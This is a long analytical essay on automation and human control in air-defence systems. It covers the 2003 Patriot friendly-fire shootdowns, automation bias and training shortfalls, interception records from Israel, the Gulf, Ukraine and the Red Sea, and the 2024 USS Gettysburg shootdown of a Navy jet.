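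The 1991 Gulf War ended that caution. Crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi Scuds came too fast to engage manually. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, which he attributes to errors in classification and identification, but no crew shot one down. The Army came home confident in automatic mode, with little basis. Patriot had probably stopped few Scuds, and a few weeks without a friendly shootdown is weak evidence about how often a rare error occurs.

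### What Hawley predicted

In 1992, Hawley read the research on how people work with automated systems and concluded that the Army was "headed for trouble" if it kept relying on automatic mode. He failed to persuade the people who developed Patriot and its training, and set out his case in an unpublished paper. Twelve years later he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns. A warrant officer on the investigating team told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened.

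That story depends on Hawley's memory, and the 1992 text is not public. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) is an updated version, but it discusses the 2003 war and cites research from 2004, so it cannot show what he knew in 1992.

A research note from well before the war is better evidence. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command and Control Systems*, warned that operators who mostly watch a computer lose track of the situation and get out of practice, so they react slowly when something goes wrong. He said the Army still trained them much as it had trained the operators of manual systems. He also doubted that semi-automatic mode gave people real control, because operators had to press keys in response to the computer's decisions, which he compared to making routine entries in a logbook. He foresaw that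 crews would be bad at catching the software's errors, but he did not mention friendly fire or misclassified tracks.

Hawley proposed a remedy relevant to 2003, which was to let operators choose how much work to hand to the computer. They could, for example, identify tracks largely by hand, then let the computer manage the engagement. Hawley planned to test this on a simulator, but the money ran out before his team finished building it, and he admitted he had no evidence the remedy would work. He also thought that good enough software might let the Army cut training, so he was less opposed to automation in 1994 than his later reputation suggests.

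The Army had a more specific warning from its own operational tests, a series of which, according to Hawley, had shown that Patriot's software misclassified tracks. Engineers did not fully fix the problem in later versions, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could. Hawley gives no dates or error rates, but the tests are still the strongest evidence that the shootdowns were foreseeable, because they revealed the same kind of fault that was later involved in the shootdowns.

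Specialists in human factors, Hawley's own field, also failed to press the point. When he reviewed about 20 years of their Patriot assessments, he found that the early ones concentrated on controls, symbols and questionnaires, and that none mentioned Vincennes. Test results showed signs of the later problems, but the assessors did not raise the alarm. Others on the programme dismissed the signs as training problems to fix later, and mostly never fixed them.

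### Less training for a harder job

After 1991, the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Patriot's developers had assumed that automation would reduce the need for training. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain why automation tends to increase that need. Engineers automate a task because they think a computer does it better than people, and then expect people to spot the computer's mistakes. Spotting them takes more knowledge than following the computer's recommendations.

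It also takes attention that people cannot sustain. The general who asked Hawley to study the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Research that Hawley and colleagues cite found that even highly motivated operators struggle to keep watching a screen for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

The crews' skills had narrowed too. According to an Army briefing on the war's lessons, reported by Government Executive, 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened Patriot officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills". *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

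Hawley and Mares point out that the Navy had faced the same problem after Vincennes. The Navy spent more than ten years on research and concluded that Aegis crews needed to train as whole teams and practise adapting to situations that did not fit the routine. Much of that work predated the invasion of Iraq, so the Army had a model to follow.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

A Defense Science Board task force on Patriot, set up in August 2003, found that the encrypted IFF signal, Mode 4, had "performed very poorly". This was no surprise, because the signal had also done badly in many exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. According to the Army briefing, one reason was that so many systems were sending IFF signals that they overloaded the aircraft's transponders. The task force wanted Mode 4 repaired and safe corridors set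 up for returning aircraft, so that pilots' safety would not depend on IFF alone.

Crews also lacked a shared picture of the sky. Patriot batteries, AWACS planes and Aegis ships each had useful data, but the military did not have the communication links or software to combine it reliably. As a result, "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone". The battery that shot down the Tornado was more isolated than most, but the task force thought the problem affected the whole air-defence system. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, told Government Executive that joint tests had shown these communication problems since the early 1990s.

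The third shortfall was that the protocol was largely automatic and operators were trained to trust the software. The task force thought this design would be necessary under a heavy missile attack, but Iraq's attack was light. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The task force recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

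### How a one-in-a-million error becomes a common one

About 60 Patriot units took part in the war, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft "in the millions". If each of the 41,000 sorties had passed every unit once, the total would have been about 2.46 million.

The table assumes a round 2 million sightings and software that recognises every real missile. The error rates and the 900-missile attack are invented for illustration. The number of friendly aircraft declared threats is the number of sightings multiplied by the error rate. The last column is that number divided by all declared threats, real and false.

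| Chance of mislabelling a friendly aircraft, per sighting | Real missiles | Friendly aircraft declared as threats | Friendly share of all declared threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 1 in 1 million | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

Even when the software labels friendly aircraft correctly 99.9999 per cent of the time, nearly one in five of its warnings is false. If the same software faced 900 missiles, about one warning in 450 would be false. Whether a crew should trust automatic mode can therefore change from one war to another, even if the software stays the same.

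The 18 per cent matches the real record of two friendly jets in 11 engagements only because the assumed numbers were chosen to reproduce it. The true rate of false labels was probably higher than one in a million, because crews rejected some of them, such as the 15 supposed missiles that appeared on one battery's screen the day after Nathan White's death. The errors also clustered, since a descending jet with a dead transponder was far more likely to get a false label than a typical aircraft.

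Whether to fire at a target that has an 18 per cent chance of being friendly depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If the software is right 82 per cent of the time, firing does less expected harm than holding fire unless killing a friendly aircrew is more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through.

But the results behind that average differed greatly by label. American crews fired at ten tracks labelled as ballistic missiles, and nine were real. The only track they fired at that was labelled as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. Aircraft usually carry anti-radiation missiles, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so that label deserved much more suspicion. On the third night of the invasion, however, a crew could not be sure that the Iraqi air force would stay on the ground.

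A second check can help a great deal. Suppose that, in the one-in-a-million case with nine missiles, a crew examines each declared threat, catches nine in ten of the friendly aircraft and wrongly dismisses one in 100 real missiles. Friendly aircraft then fall from 18 per cent of the targets to about 2 per cent, and the crew still engages 99 per cent of the missiles. This works only if the crew has time to look at evidence that the software has not already used. Hawley says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British inquiry put it at a minute. Coyle suggested a remedy that needs no extra time, telling the Los Angeles Times in April 2003 that if crews could not tell a missile from an aeroplane, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement".

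### What Patriot saved and what its errors cost

Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they had orders to defend. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and found that none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Other sensors observed the eight successes, so this record is far more reliable than the Army's claims from 1991. The missiles were easier targets than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up in flight. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* says the Army did not fully explain why Patriot did not engage several other Iraqi missiles.

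Patriot also killed three airmen and destroyed two jets. Nobody knows where the nine missiles would have landed, but a missile that hit the Dhahran barracks in 1991 killed 28 people, so preventing a single hit like that would have saved many more lives than Patriot took. Judged only by lives, using Patriot in 2003 was probably better than not deploying it.

The shootdowns also made pilots afraid of their own side's defences. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that allied aircrews had "a notable spike in their stress levels" whenever they flew within Patriot's range. A pilot trying to evade a friendly radar has less attention for the mission, but the military effect is hard to measure.

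The Air Force's response could have done much more harm. After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage, even in self-defence. In Hawley's words, the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". Crews could then fire only with specific approval from Air Force controllers, and a ballistic missile would often arrive before the controllers could give it.

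There turned out to be no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, so nobody died because of the withdrawal, but the Air Force could not have known that in advance. If Iraq had kept a reserve of missiles, coalition troops would have faced them without much of their best defence. Two mistaken shots had put much of that defence out of use, which Iraq's forces could not do. This supports the claim that unreliable automation can destroy the advantage it is supposed to provide. The support is limited, because the missiles never came and the description of the withdrawal comes from Hawley. He reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place, so the Army had not regained the authority 14 years later.

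### What the Army repaired, and what later tests found

Hawley thinks the Army's most important change after 2003 was accepting that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added the Weapon Safe setting and let more people check a decision to fire. It also tried out a Fire Coordination Center, modelled on an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre, in the battalion's command post, because it no longer considered "two people inside a van" enough to run an engagement. New training exercises included incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators how to question the software's labels.

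The Army tested a major software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, in 2006 and 2007. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) gave the results in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*. Patriot worked much better with other air-defence systems than it had in 2002. But the update increased some operators' workload, and some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

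Hawley, whose team evaluated the crews in that test, reports that friendly shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". He gives no count, and testers choose difficult scenarios, so the result cannot be converted into a rate for combat. He also says the Army's request to release the software mostly ignored the problems with operators and training.

Training improved less than the equipment. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal in 2011 that units could now get extra simulators, but that the Army had done little about structured practice aimed at building expertise, the teaching method his team considered more important. The Army also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient.

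By 2017, the Army was testing Build 8, a Patriot update meant to improve IFF and reduce false tracks. DOT&E found that Patriot hit all five targets in flight tests, but that training "remained inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", as it had been in tests of three earlier updates. That same year, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

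DOT&E also repeated two old requests. In 2005 it had asked for tests during joint exercises with many types of aircraft, which would more closely resemble the crowded skies over Iraq. It had also asked for a flight test against a target that behaved like an anti-radiation missile, and the Army had scheduled one for December 2007. DOT&E was still asking for that test in 2017, 14 years after a crew mistook a Tornado for such a missile.

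### An old weapon in a new use

Patriot had been in service for 19 years when it shot down the Tornado, so the weapon itself was not premature, but its use had changed. In 1998, DOT&E's *PATRIOT PAC-3 MISSILE SYSTEM* still described it as an anti-aircraft weapon with a "limited" defence against ballistic missiles. By 2003, missile defence was its main job, and its crews relied on a mode that crews had originally been told to avoid.

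Hawley writes that developers and users arrived at this change "by degrees", as each upgrade gave the computer more of the work. Each upgrade looked like an improvement to a proven weapon, so the Army never had an obvious moment to test the result as a new one. The new use was premature in that crews went to war without learning how the software could fail.

Haste explains little about these errors. The Army had 12 years between its two wars with Iraq, $3 billion for improvements and test results that showed the fault. Another year would have helped only if someone had used it to tighten the criteria for classifying a target as a missile or to retrain the crews.

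The clearest sign of haste was that the battery went to Kuwait before its communications equipment. Waiting for the equipment might have saved the Tornado's crew, but it would have kept the battery out of action the day before the Tornado was shot down, when the battery successfully engaged an Iraqi missile.

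## Air defences that succeeded with a high degree of automation

Patriot's nine missile engagements in 2003 are a small sample. Since 2011, crews in Israel, Ukraine, the Red Sea and the Gulf states have used automated defences to shoot down thousands of rockets, missiles and drones. This record is the best evidence that automation gives a military an advantage, because some of these attacks leave too little time for a person to aim and fire.

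### How little time an attack can leave

A missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. A standard approximation for the distance at which a ship's radar can first detect it is 4.12 × (√*h* + √*m*) kilometres, where *h* and *m* are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 27.6 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, slightly slower than sound, covers that in 92 seconds, and a supersonic missile flying at 700 metres a second covers it in 39 seconds.

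Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to form a reliable track and its interceptor averages 700 metres a second. The table shows how far from the ship the interceptor would meet the missile.

| Missile speed | Crew decides in 5 seconds | In 20 seconds | In 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second | 16 km | 13 km | 5 km |
| 700 metres a second | 9 km | 3 km | The missile has already hit |

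A crew can think for 20 seconds and still have time for a second shot at the slower missile, but that delay leaves time for only one shot at the faster one. An aircraft that detects the missile from above gives the crew more time, so the shortage of time depends on the sensors as well as the missile.

The main difficulty with ballistic missiles is how many arrive together. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), a study for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), gives flight times from Iran of three to ten minutes to the nearest Gulf states and 12 to 15 minutes to Israel. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) detected 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026).

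Suppose 20 missiles come within range of one battery at the same moment, 60 seconds from impact, and the interceptors need 20 seconds to reach them. An operator who takes five seconds to approve each shot can approve eight in the 40 seconds available, and the other 12 missiles get through. Extra operators could share the work, but they would have to avoid choosing the same missile. Software can assign interceptors to all 20 almost at once.

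A missile flight of several minutes gives a commander who receives a launch warning time to check for friendly aircraft and switch the battery to automatic mode against ballistic missiles only. The commander can switch it back afterwards. A large salvo makes it impractical for people to approve every shot, but they can still control when the system may fire and at which targets.

### What an interception rate counts

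Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, made its first interception in April 2011. Its software predicts where each rocket will land, so crews can ignore those heading for empty ground. During eight days of fighting in November 2012, the Israeli military counted 1,506 rockets from Gaza. Iron Dome intercepted 421 of them. Another 58 hit built-up areas, 875 fell in open country and 152 failed at launch. The military reported a success rate of about 84 per cent, counting only rockets that threatened built-up areas. This is a reasonable measure, because the system is designed to let harmless rockets fall, but outsiders have to trust the military's count of the threatening ones.

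The figures for the 12-day war of June 2025 need the same care. JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* (2025) counts 574 Iranian ballistic missiles, 273 interceptions and 49 hits on populated areas, infrastructure and bases. JINSA's *Operation Rising Lion Exposes Strain on U.S.-Israel Air Defenses* gives an interception rate of 85 per cent, which is 273 divided by the 322 missiles that threatened those places. The other 252 presumably failed or fell where they did little harm. Binnie's *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted* reports that the Israeli defence ministry's figure of 86 per cent was its first precise one for ballistic missile defence. JNS's *Israeli missile defense prevented $15b in damage during Iran war* presents that figure as a share of all missiles launched towards Israel. This cannot be correct if JINSA's counts are roughly right, because 86 per cent of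 574 would be 494 interceptions.

| Attack | Launched or detected | Intercepted | Share intercepted | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets from Gaza, November 2012 | 1,506 | 421 | 28% | 58 in built-up areas |
| Iranian ballistic missiles at Israel, June 2025 | 574 | 273 | 48% | 49 |
| Iranian ballistic missiles at the UAE, first week of the 2026 war | 205 | 190 | 93% | 2 on land (13 more fell in the sea) |
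| Iranian drones at the UAE, same week | 1,184 | 1,110 | 94% | 74 fell inside the country |

The UAE figures come from its government, as reported by The National (2026). In *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, Fainberg and Fadlon give official totals of 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones intercepted by the ceasefire of 8 April, with interception rates above 95 per cent. They add that censorship makes the rates difficult to verify.

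Even the number of missiles Iran launched at Israel in 2026 is uncertain. Israel Hayom's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) gives the Israeli military's count as about 550, while The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026) gives it as about 650. Defence analyst Federico Borsari told The New Arab that the Israeli data were "fragmentary" but that official statements implied an interception rate of about 92 per cent by late March. The military's later summary listed 90 impacts, or 14 to 16 per cent of launches, depending on the count used. Missiles with cluster warheads, which scatter dozens of small bombs, caused 64 of the impacts.

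Performance got worse as the war continued. According to Cicurel, 3 per cent of the missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas in the first two weeks, but about 27 per cent did between 13 and 22 March. Crews need to hit a cluster missile above the atmosphere, before it releases its bombs. Only two interceptors in the region, the Israeli Arrow 3 and the American SM-3, could do that, and Israel was trying to save its stock.

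### How far to trust the figures

Official interception rates have been too high before. The Times of Israel's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting* gives a rate of around 90 per cent for June 2025, similar to the rates for Iran's two attacks in 2024. After the second of those attacks, in October 2024, the analyst Decker Eveleth counted as many as 32 impact points at Israel's Nevatim air base in satellite images. That is up to about 16 per cent of the roughly 200 missiles Iran fired, at one base alone. Israel may have chosen not to defend some parts of the base, but in that case the official rate does not measure the share of all missiles that were stopped.

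Theodore Postol, who did much to discredit the Army's claims about Patriot in 1991, argued in 2014 from the smoke trails in videos that Iron Dome was destroying perhaps 5 per cent of rocket warheads, because many interceptors were chasing rockets from behind. His preliminary estimate for Patriot against Iranian ballistic missiles is also below 5 per cent. The military analyst Winslow Wheeler cited the Patriot estimate in a column for Responsible Statecraft. *Перехватить нельзя потратить* (2026), from Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding, relayed the column on 2 December.

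A rate as low as 5 per cent is hard to believe for the regional defence as a whole. Cicurel counted about 1,560 Iranian ballistic missiles and just over 90 hits by late March 2026. If the defenders had destroyed only 5 per cent of the missiles, almost 1,400 others would have to have fallen harmlessly or unreported. Censors could hide some impacts, but probably not that many. Patriot may still have done worse than the headline rates imply, since it shared the work with Arrow, warships and THAAD, an American system that intercepts missiles at higher altitudes.

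A defence can also stop a high share of missiles even if each interceptor is less reliable. According to *How Did Israel's Missile Defense Perform in the "12-Day War"?*, a single Arrow interceptor probably succeeds 80 to 90 per cent of the time. If a defence fires two interceptors at the same missile and each has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, both miss 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the defence succeeds 96 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the two shots fail independently, and firing two interceptors at each missile uses them up twice as fast as firing one.

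By summer, interceptor stocks were running low. Three American soldiers died in Iranian attacks on a base in Jordan on 17 and 18 July. In *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026), an unnamed US official says that crews were letting some missiles through to save interceptors when they judged that no American lives were at risk. The missiles that got through could also do very expensive damage. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) describes hits on radars, satellite links and aircraft in five Gulf countries. Cicurel values one of the damaged radars, in Qatar, at about $1.1 billion.

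### Patriot in Ukraine and Aegis in the Red Sea

Ukraine received its first Patriot batteries in April 2023. On 4 May, a crew near Kyiv shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian ballistic missile launched from an aircraft. The Pentagon confirmed the interception. Twelve days later, Ukraine said it had destroyed six Kinzhals in one night, although the attack damaged part of a Patriot battery.

Patriot later became less effective. The Financial Times reported in October 2025, using Ukrainian air force data, that Ukraine had intercepted 37 per cent of Russian ballistic missiles in August but only 6 per cent in September. Russia had apparently modified the missiles to swerve in their final dive. This is good evidence for one part of the case for speed, that a defender who takes years to update software will fall behind an enemy who can change its missiles within months.

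American warships in the Red Sea began shooting down missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement in October 2023. The Navy said in January 2025 that its ships had fired nearly 400 munitions in 15 months, including 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 interceptors. No Houthi weapon had hit an American warship. These numbers do not give an interception rate, because some of the Houthi weapons would have missed anyway.

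The closest call came on 30 January 2024, when a cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely. The ship shot it down with its Phalanx, the type of gun that never fired aboard Stark. At 300 metres a second, the missile was about five seconds from impact.

### What people still decided

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among weapons that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. Public accounts often treat this ability as evidence that crews used the weapons this way in a particular battle.

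| System | What the software can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome | Track rockets, predict where they will land and recommend an interception | Whether to launch, in most public descriptions |
| Patriot | Track, classify and rank targets, and fire in automatic mode | Which mode to use, and each launch in semi-automatic mode |
| Aegis | Track and identify targets, and fire if the crew has activated that function | Which functions to activate, and otherwise each launch |
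| Phalanx | Find, track and shoot at a close target in automatic mode | When to turn automatic mode on and off |

The people who approved launches often had very little time. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US naval forces in the region, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that crews had nine to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at a Houthi ballistic missile. A person can stop an obvious mistake in that time but can hardly investigate a doubtful track. Hawley criticised the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In practice, he wrote, it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

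After 2003, the Army made Patriot's level of automation depend on the type of target. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes an Army manual under which crews may engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a human decides whether to fire. Crews typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This makes sense for ballistic missiles, which leave crews the least time to react and fly least like friendly jets. But Patriot had misidentified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the rule would not have protected its crew.

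The interception record shows that automated tracking, prediction and guidance are essential, since no human could do the calculations in time. None of the published figures separates automatic from semi-automatic launches, so the record is much weaker evidence that software should also make the final decision to fire, except in the last few seconds before impact.

### How the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis

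Two military services can run similar automation very differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis.

Navy crews can switch on parts of Aegis's automation separately. One set of rules sends IFF signals automatically within a chosen area, another assigns identities to tracks, and a third clears false tracks, such as weather, from the screen. Several trained sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. By contrast, the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, which reinforced Patriot crews' trust in the software.

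Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its rules and training. Their comparison supports this, but it cannot show how much safer the Navy's approach is, because an Aegis ship has a larger team than a Patriot battery and usually operates in less crowded skies. Some of their history also overstates how well the systems performed. They credit Patriot with "consistent success" in 1991, and they say Aegis identified Iran Air Flight 655 as civilian, when it had only recorded a civilian transponder code.

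Doubting the equipment does not always make a crew slower to shoot. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned that IFF equipment might be faulty, then told crews to "assume that the contact is an enemy" if they were short of time and had not received a correct reply. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet in December 2024, so the Navy's approach has not prevented friendly fire. Still, the comparison shows that a military can change how much crews rely on a system without waiting for new software.

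### What the successes have in common

The most successful systems had narrow tasks. A short-range rocket follows a path that no airliner would fly, so it is much easier to classify than an unknown aircraft. When Iron Dome fires at a harmless rocket, it usually wastes only an interceptor.

The crews also had time to prepare. Before the June 2025 war, Israel had upgraded Arrow and tested Iron Dome against drone swarms. Alma's *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front* counts more than 1,000 Iranian drones launched in that war, 982 interceptions and one hit. In the Gulf, US Central Command had spent years linking its partners' warning systems, and in January 2026 it opened a joint air-defence centre in Qatar. Training is harder to assess, because the first Ukrainian Patriot crews took a course of only about ten weeks in Oklahoma but already had air-defence experience.

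Bombing also contributed to the defenders' high interception rates by reducing the size of Iran's salvos. Cicurel reports that Iran fired more than 430 ballistic missiles on the first day of the 2026 war but fewer than 30 a day in the second week, largely because American and Israeli aircraft had destroyed launchers.

Iron Dome put few friendly aircraft at risk, but many were flying over the Gulf in 2026. On 1 March, during the heaviest Iranian fire, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E jets. Air defences can therefore stop more than 90 per cent of incoming missiles and still endanger friendly aircraft.

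### How quickly Israel fielded Iron Dome

Iron Dome is the best example of a fast programme that worked. In August 2005, Danny Gold, who ran research and development at Israel's defence ministry, decided to pursue it. Israel's State Comptroller later criticised him for ordering full development before the responsible authorities had approved it. The defence minister chose Iron Dome in February 2007. The military deployed the first battery on 27 March 2011, and its crew shot down a rocket 11 days later. Iron Dome took four years to go from selection to combat, whereas Aegis took 14 years to go from its main contract to its first cruiser.

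Gold bypassed approvals, but Iron Dome's developer, Rafael, still tested the system, shooting down rockets in 2009 and 2010 before the military relied on it. When the first battery deployed, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu warned that it would not provide complete protection. Early failures would also have done little harm by military standards. Israelis still had sirens and shelters, so a missed rocket would have left them about as exposed as they had been without the system. By these measures, Iron Dome was not deployed prematurely, even though it was developed quickly.

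Israel has also upgraded its defences quickly. One new version of Arrow entered service a week before the June 2025 war. Arrow already had a long test history and crews who knew it, and the new version was meant for the same kind of target. Such an upgrade carries less risk than giving an old weapon a new role, as the US Army did with Patriot.

In 2026, the defenders most urgently needed more interceptors. *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (Watkins, 2026) still described critical shortages in September. Weeks before the war, the Department of War had agreed with Lockheed Martin to raise annual production of the latest Patriot interceptor from 620 to 2,000, though the increase would take seven years. Software could make the supply last longer. Cicurel recommends assigning each incoming missile to the best-placed battery in the region, whichever country owns it,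 so that allies do not run out while their neighbours have interceptors to spare.

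## Friendly fire by USS Gettysburg in 2024 and in the Iran war of 2026

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet seconds after its crew of two ejected, and the second passed about 100 feet behind another jet. The ship's crew had mistaken both aircraft for cruise missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. Gettysburg carried a modernised version of Aegis, the system USS Vincennes used in 1988. The Vincennes crew misread accurate data recorded by Aegis, but on Gettysburg the equipment also failed to show the crew data that would have identified the jets.

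The Navy released its 152-page investigation report on 4 December 2025 with much of the text blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the friendly fire to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group of ships and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody spoke up firmly enough to stop a mistake. The summary does not mention faulty equipment, although the passages that journalists quoted from the full report describe a great deal of it.

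### Too little practice with the carrier

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. It needed to know where the carrier's jets were and when they would return, but the two ships had spent little time together. *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, quotes the investigators' finding that the cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before it shot down the jet. It had rejoined the group in the Red Sea about three days before the shootdown.

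Training before the deployment had also been short. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days because it had too few refuelling ships on the US East Coast. Air Force Times reports that a member of the group's staff told investigators they had to tick off each task and move on, with no chance to say "that does not work … let's try something else".

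On the evening of 21 December, Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. Nobody from Gettysburg had helped plan the attack, and people across its combat information centre did not know when the jets would leave or return, or how the Houthis might respond.

### The faults in the equipment

Gettysburg had several ways to tell a returning jet from a missile. The table combines the investigators' findings, as these three outlets report them.

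| Source of information | What it should have provided | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply from each friendly aircraft | It failed intermittently, so some replies were out of date and others never appeared on the display |
| Link 16, a radio data link | Each friendly aircraft's own report of its position and identity | It had worked badly for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening |
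| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that pools radar data from ships and aircraft | One shared track for each object | The ship's software did not always match IFF replies to these tracks |
| The ship's main radar | An unbroken track of each jet | The crew reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane | A view from above | Its radar had problems too |

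The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown. This conflicts with its own description of the IFF and radar malfunctions and with the investigators' reference to the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and data links.

Early in the deployment, according to Business Insider, the Navy had already found "significant degradation" in the system that let Gettysburg work with other ships and aircraft. The degradation affected how the cruiser tracked and identified objects and coordinated weapons. But the crew did not properly report the later failures to their superiors, and the group's staff did little about the IFF faults.

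A new team took over the combat information centre while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new team did not know the IFF was malfunctioning.

A missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence that a track is hostile when the equipment is faulty. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten friendly jets and one missile are approaching a ship, and that the IFF normally shows a reply from 98 per cent of friendly aircraft. On average, 0.2 jets will appear silent along with the missile, so a silent track has about an 83 per cent chance of being the missile (1 ÷ 1.2). If a fault makes half of the jets appear silent, the chance falls to about 17 per cent (1 ÷ 6). An operator who does not know about the fault can reason correctly and still be far too confident that a silent track is the missile.

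### The last minutes

The Houthis responded to the attack with drones and cruise missiles earlier than Gettysburg's crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. The number of jets in the air and their landing times no longer matched the plan, which his crew had barely understood.

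By 23:25 GMT, several jets were approaching the carrier to land. An aviator's account, described in The Aviationist's *Let’s Examine the Pilots’ Accounts* (2024), puts them about 20 miles from the carrier and five miles apart. Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and anyone who believes this will take an unidentified object flying towards the carrier for an enemy, whatever the IFF shows. The system displayed the two jets as "unknown", and the crew decided they were cruise missiles.

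The crew of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, saw the missile leave the ship and assumed it was chasing a drone. Then it turned towards them. About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at the second jet, whose pilot switched on the afterburners and tried to outrun the missile. The missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

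People on the carrier noticed the mistake almost at once. At 23:25, the group's legal officer saw friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled as a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer overseeing the battle for the admiral took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. The investigators thought the admiral should have prevented the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). That would have required an order within about a minute. The rest of the delay mainly endangered the third jet.

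The investigators concluded that people across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". If so, Gettysburg's crew had a better chance of avoiding the mistake than the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003, which had at most a minute. As with Vincennes and USS Sides, somebody nearby had the right answer but did not get it to the captain in time.

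### Who was to blame

The investigators called Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited what he could do. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the report, accepted some of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group from its equipment and lack of practice.

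Hodges left the ship at the end of January 2025. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025) reports that the Navy said this was on schedule. The Navy says it has held people accountable but will not say whom or how, so we can't infer from its punishments how it divided the blame between the captain and those who trained and equipped the ship.

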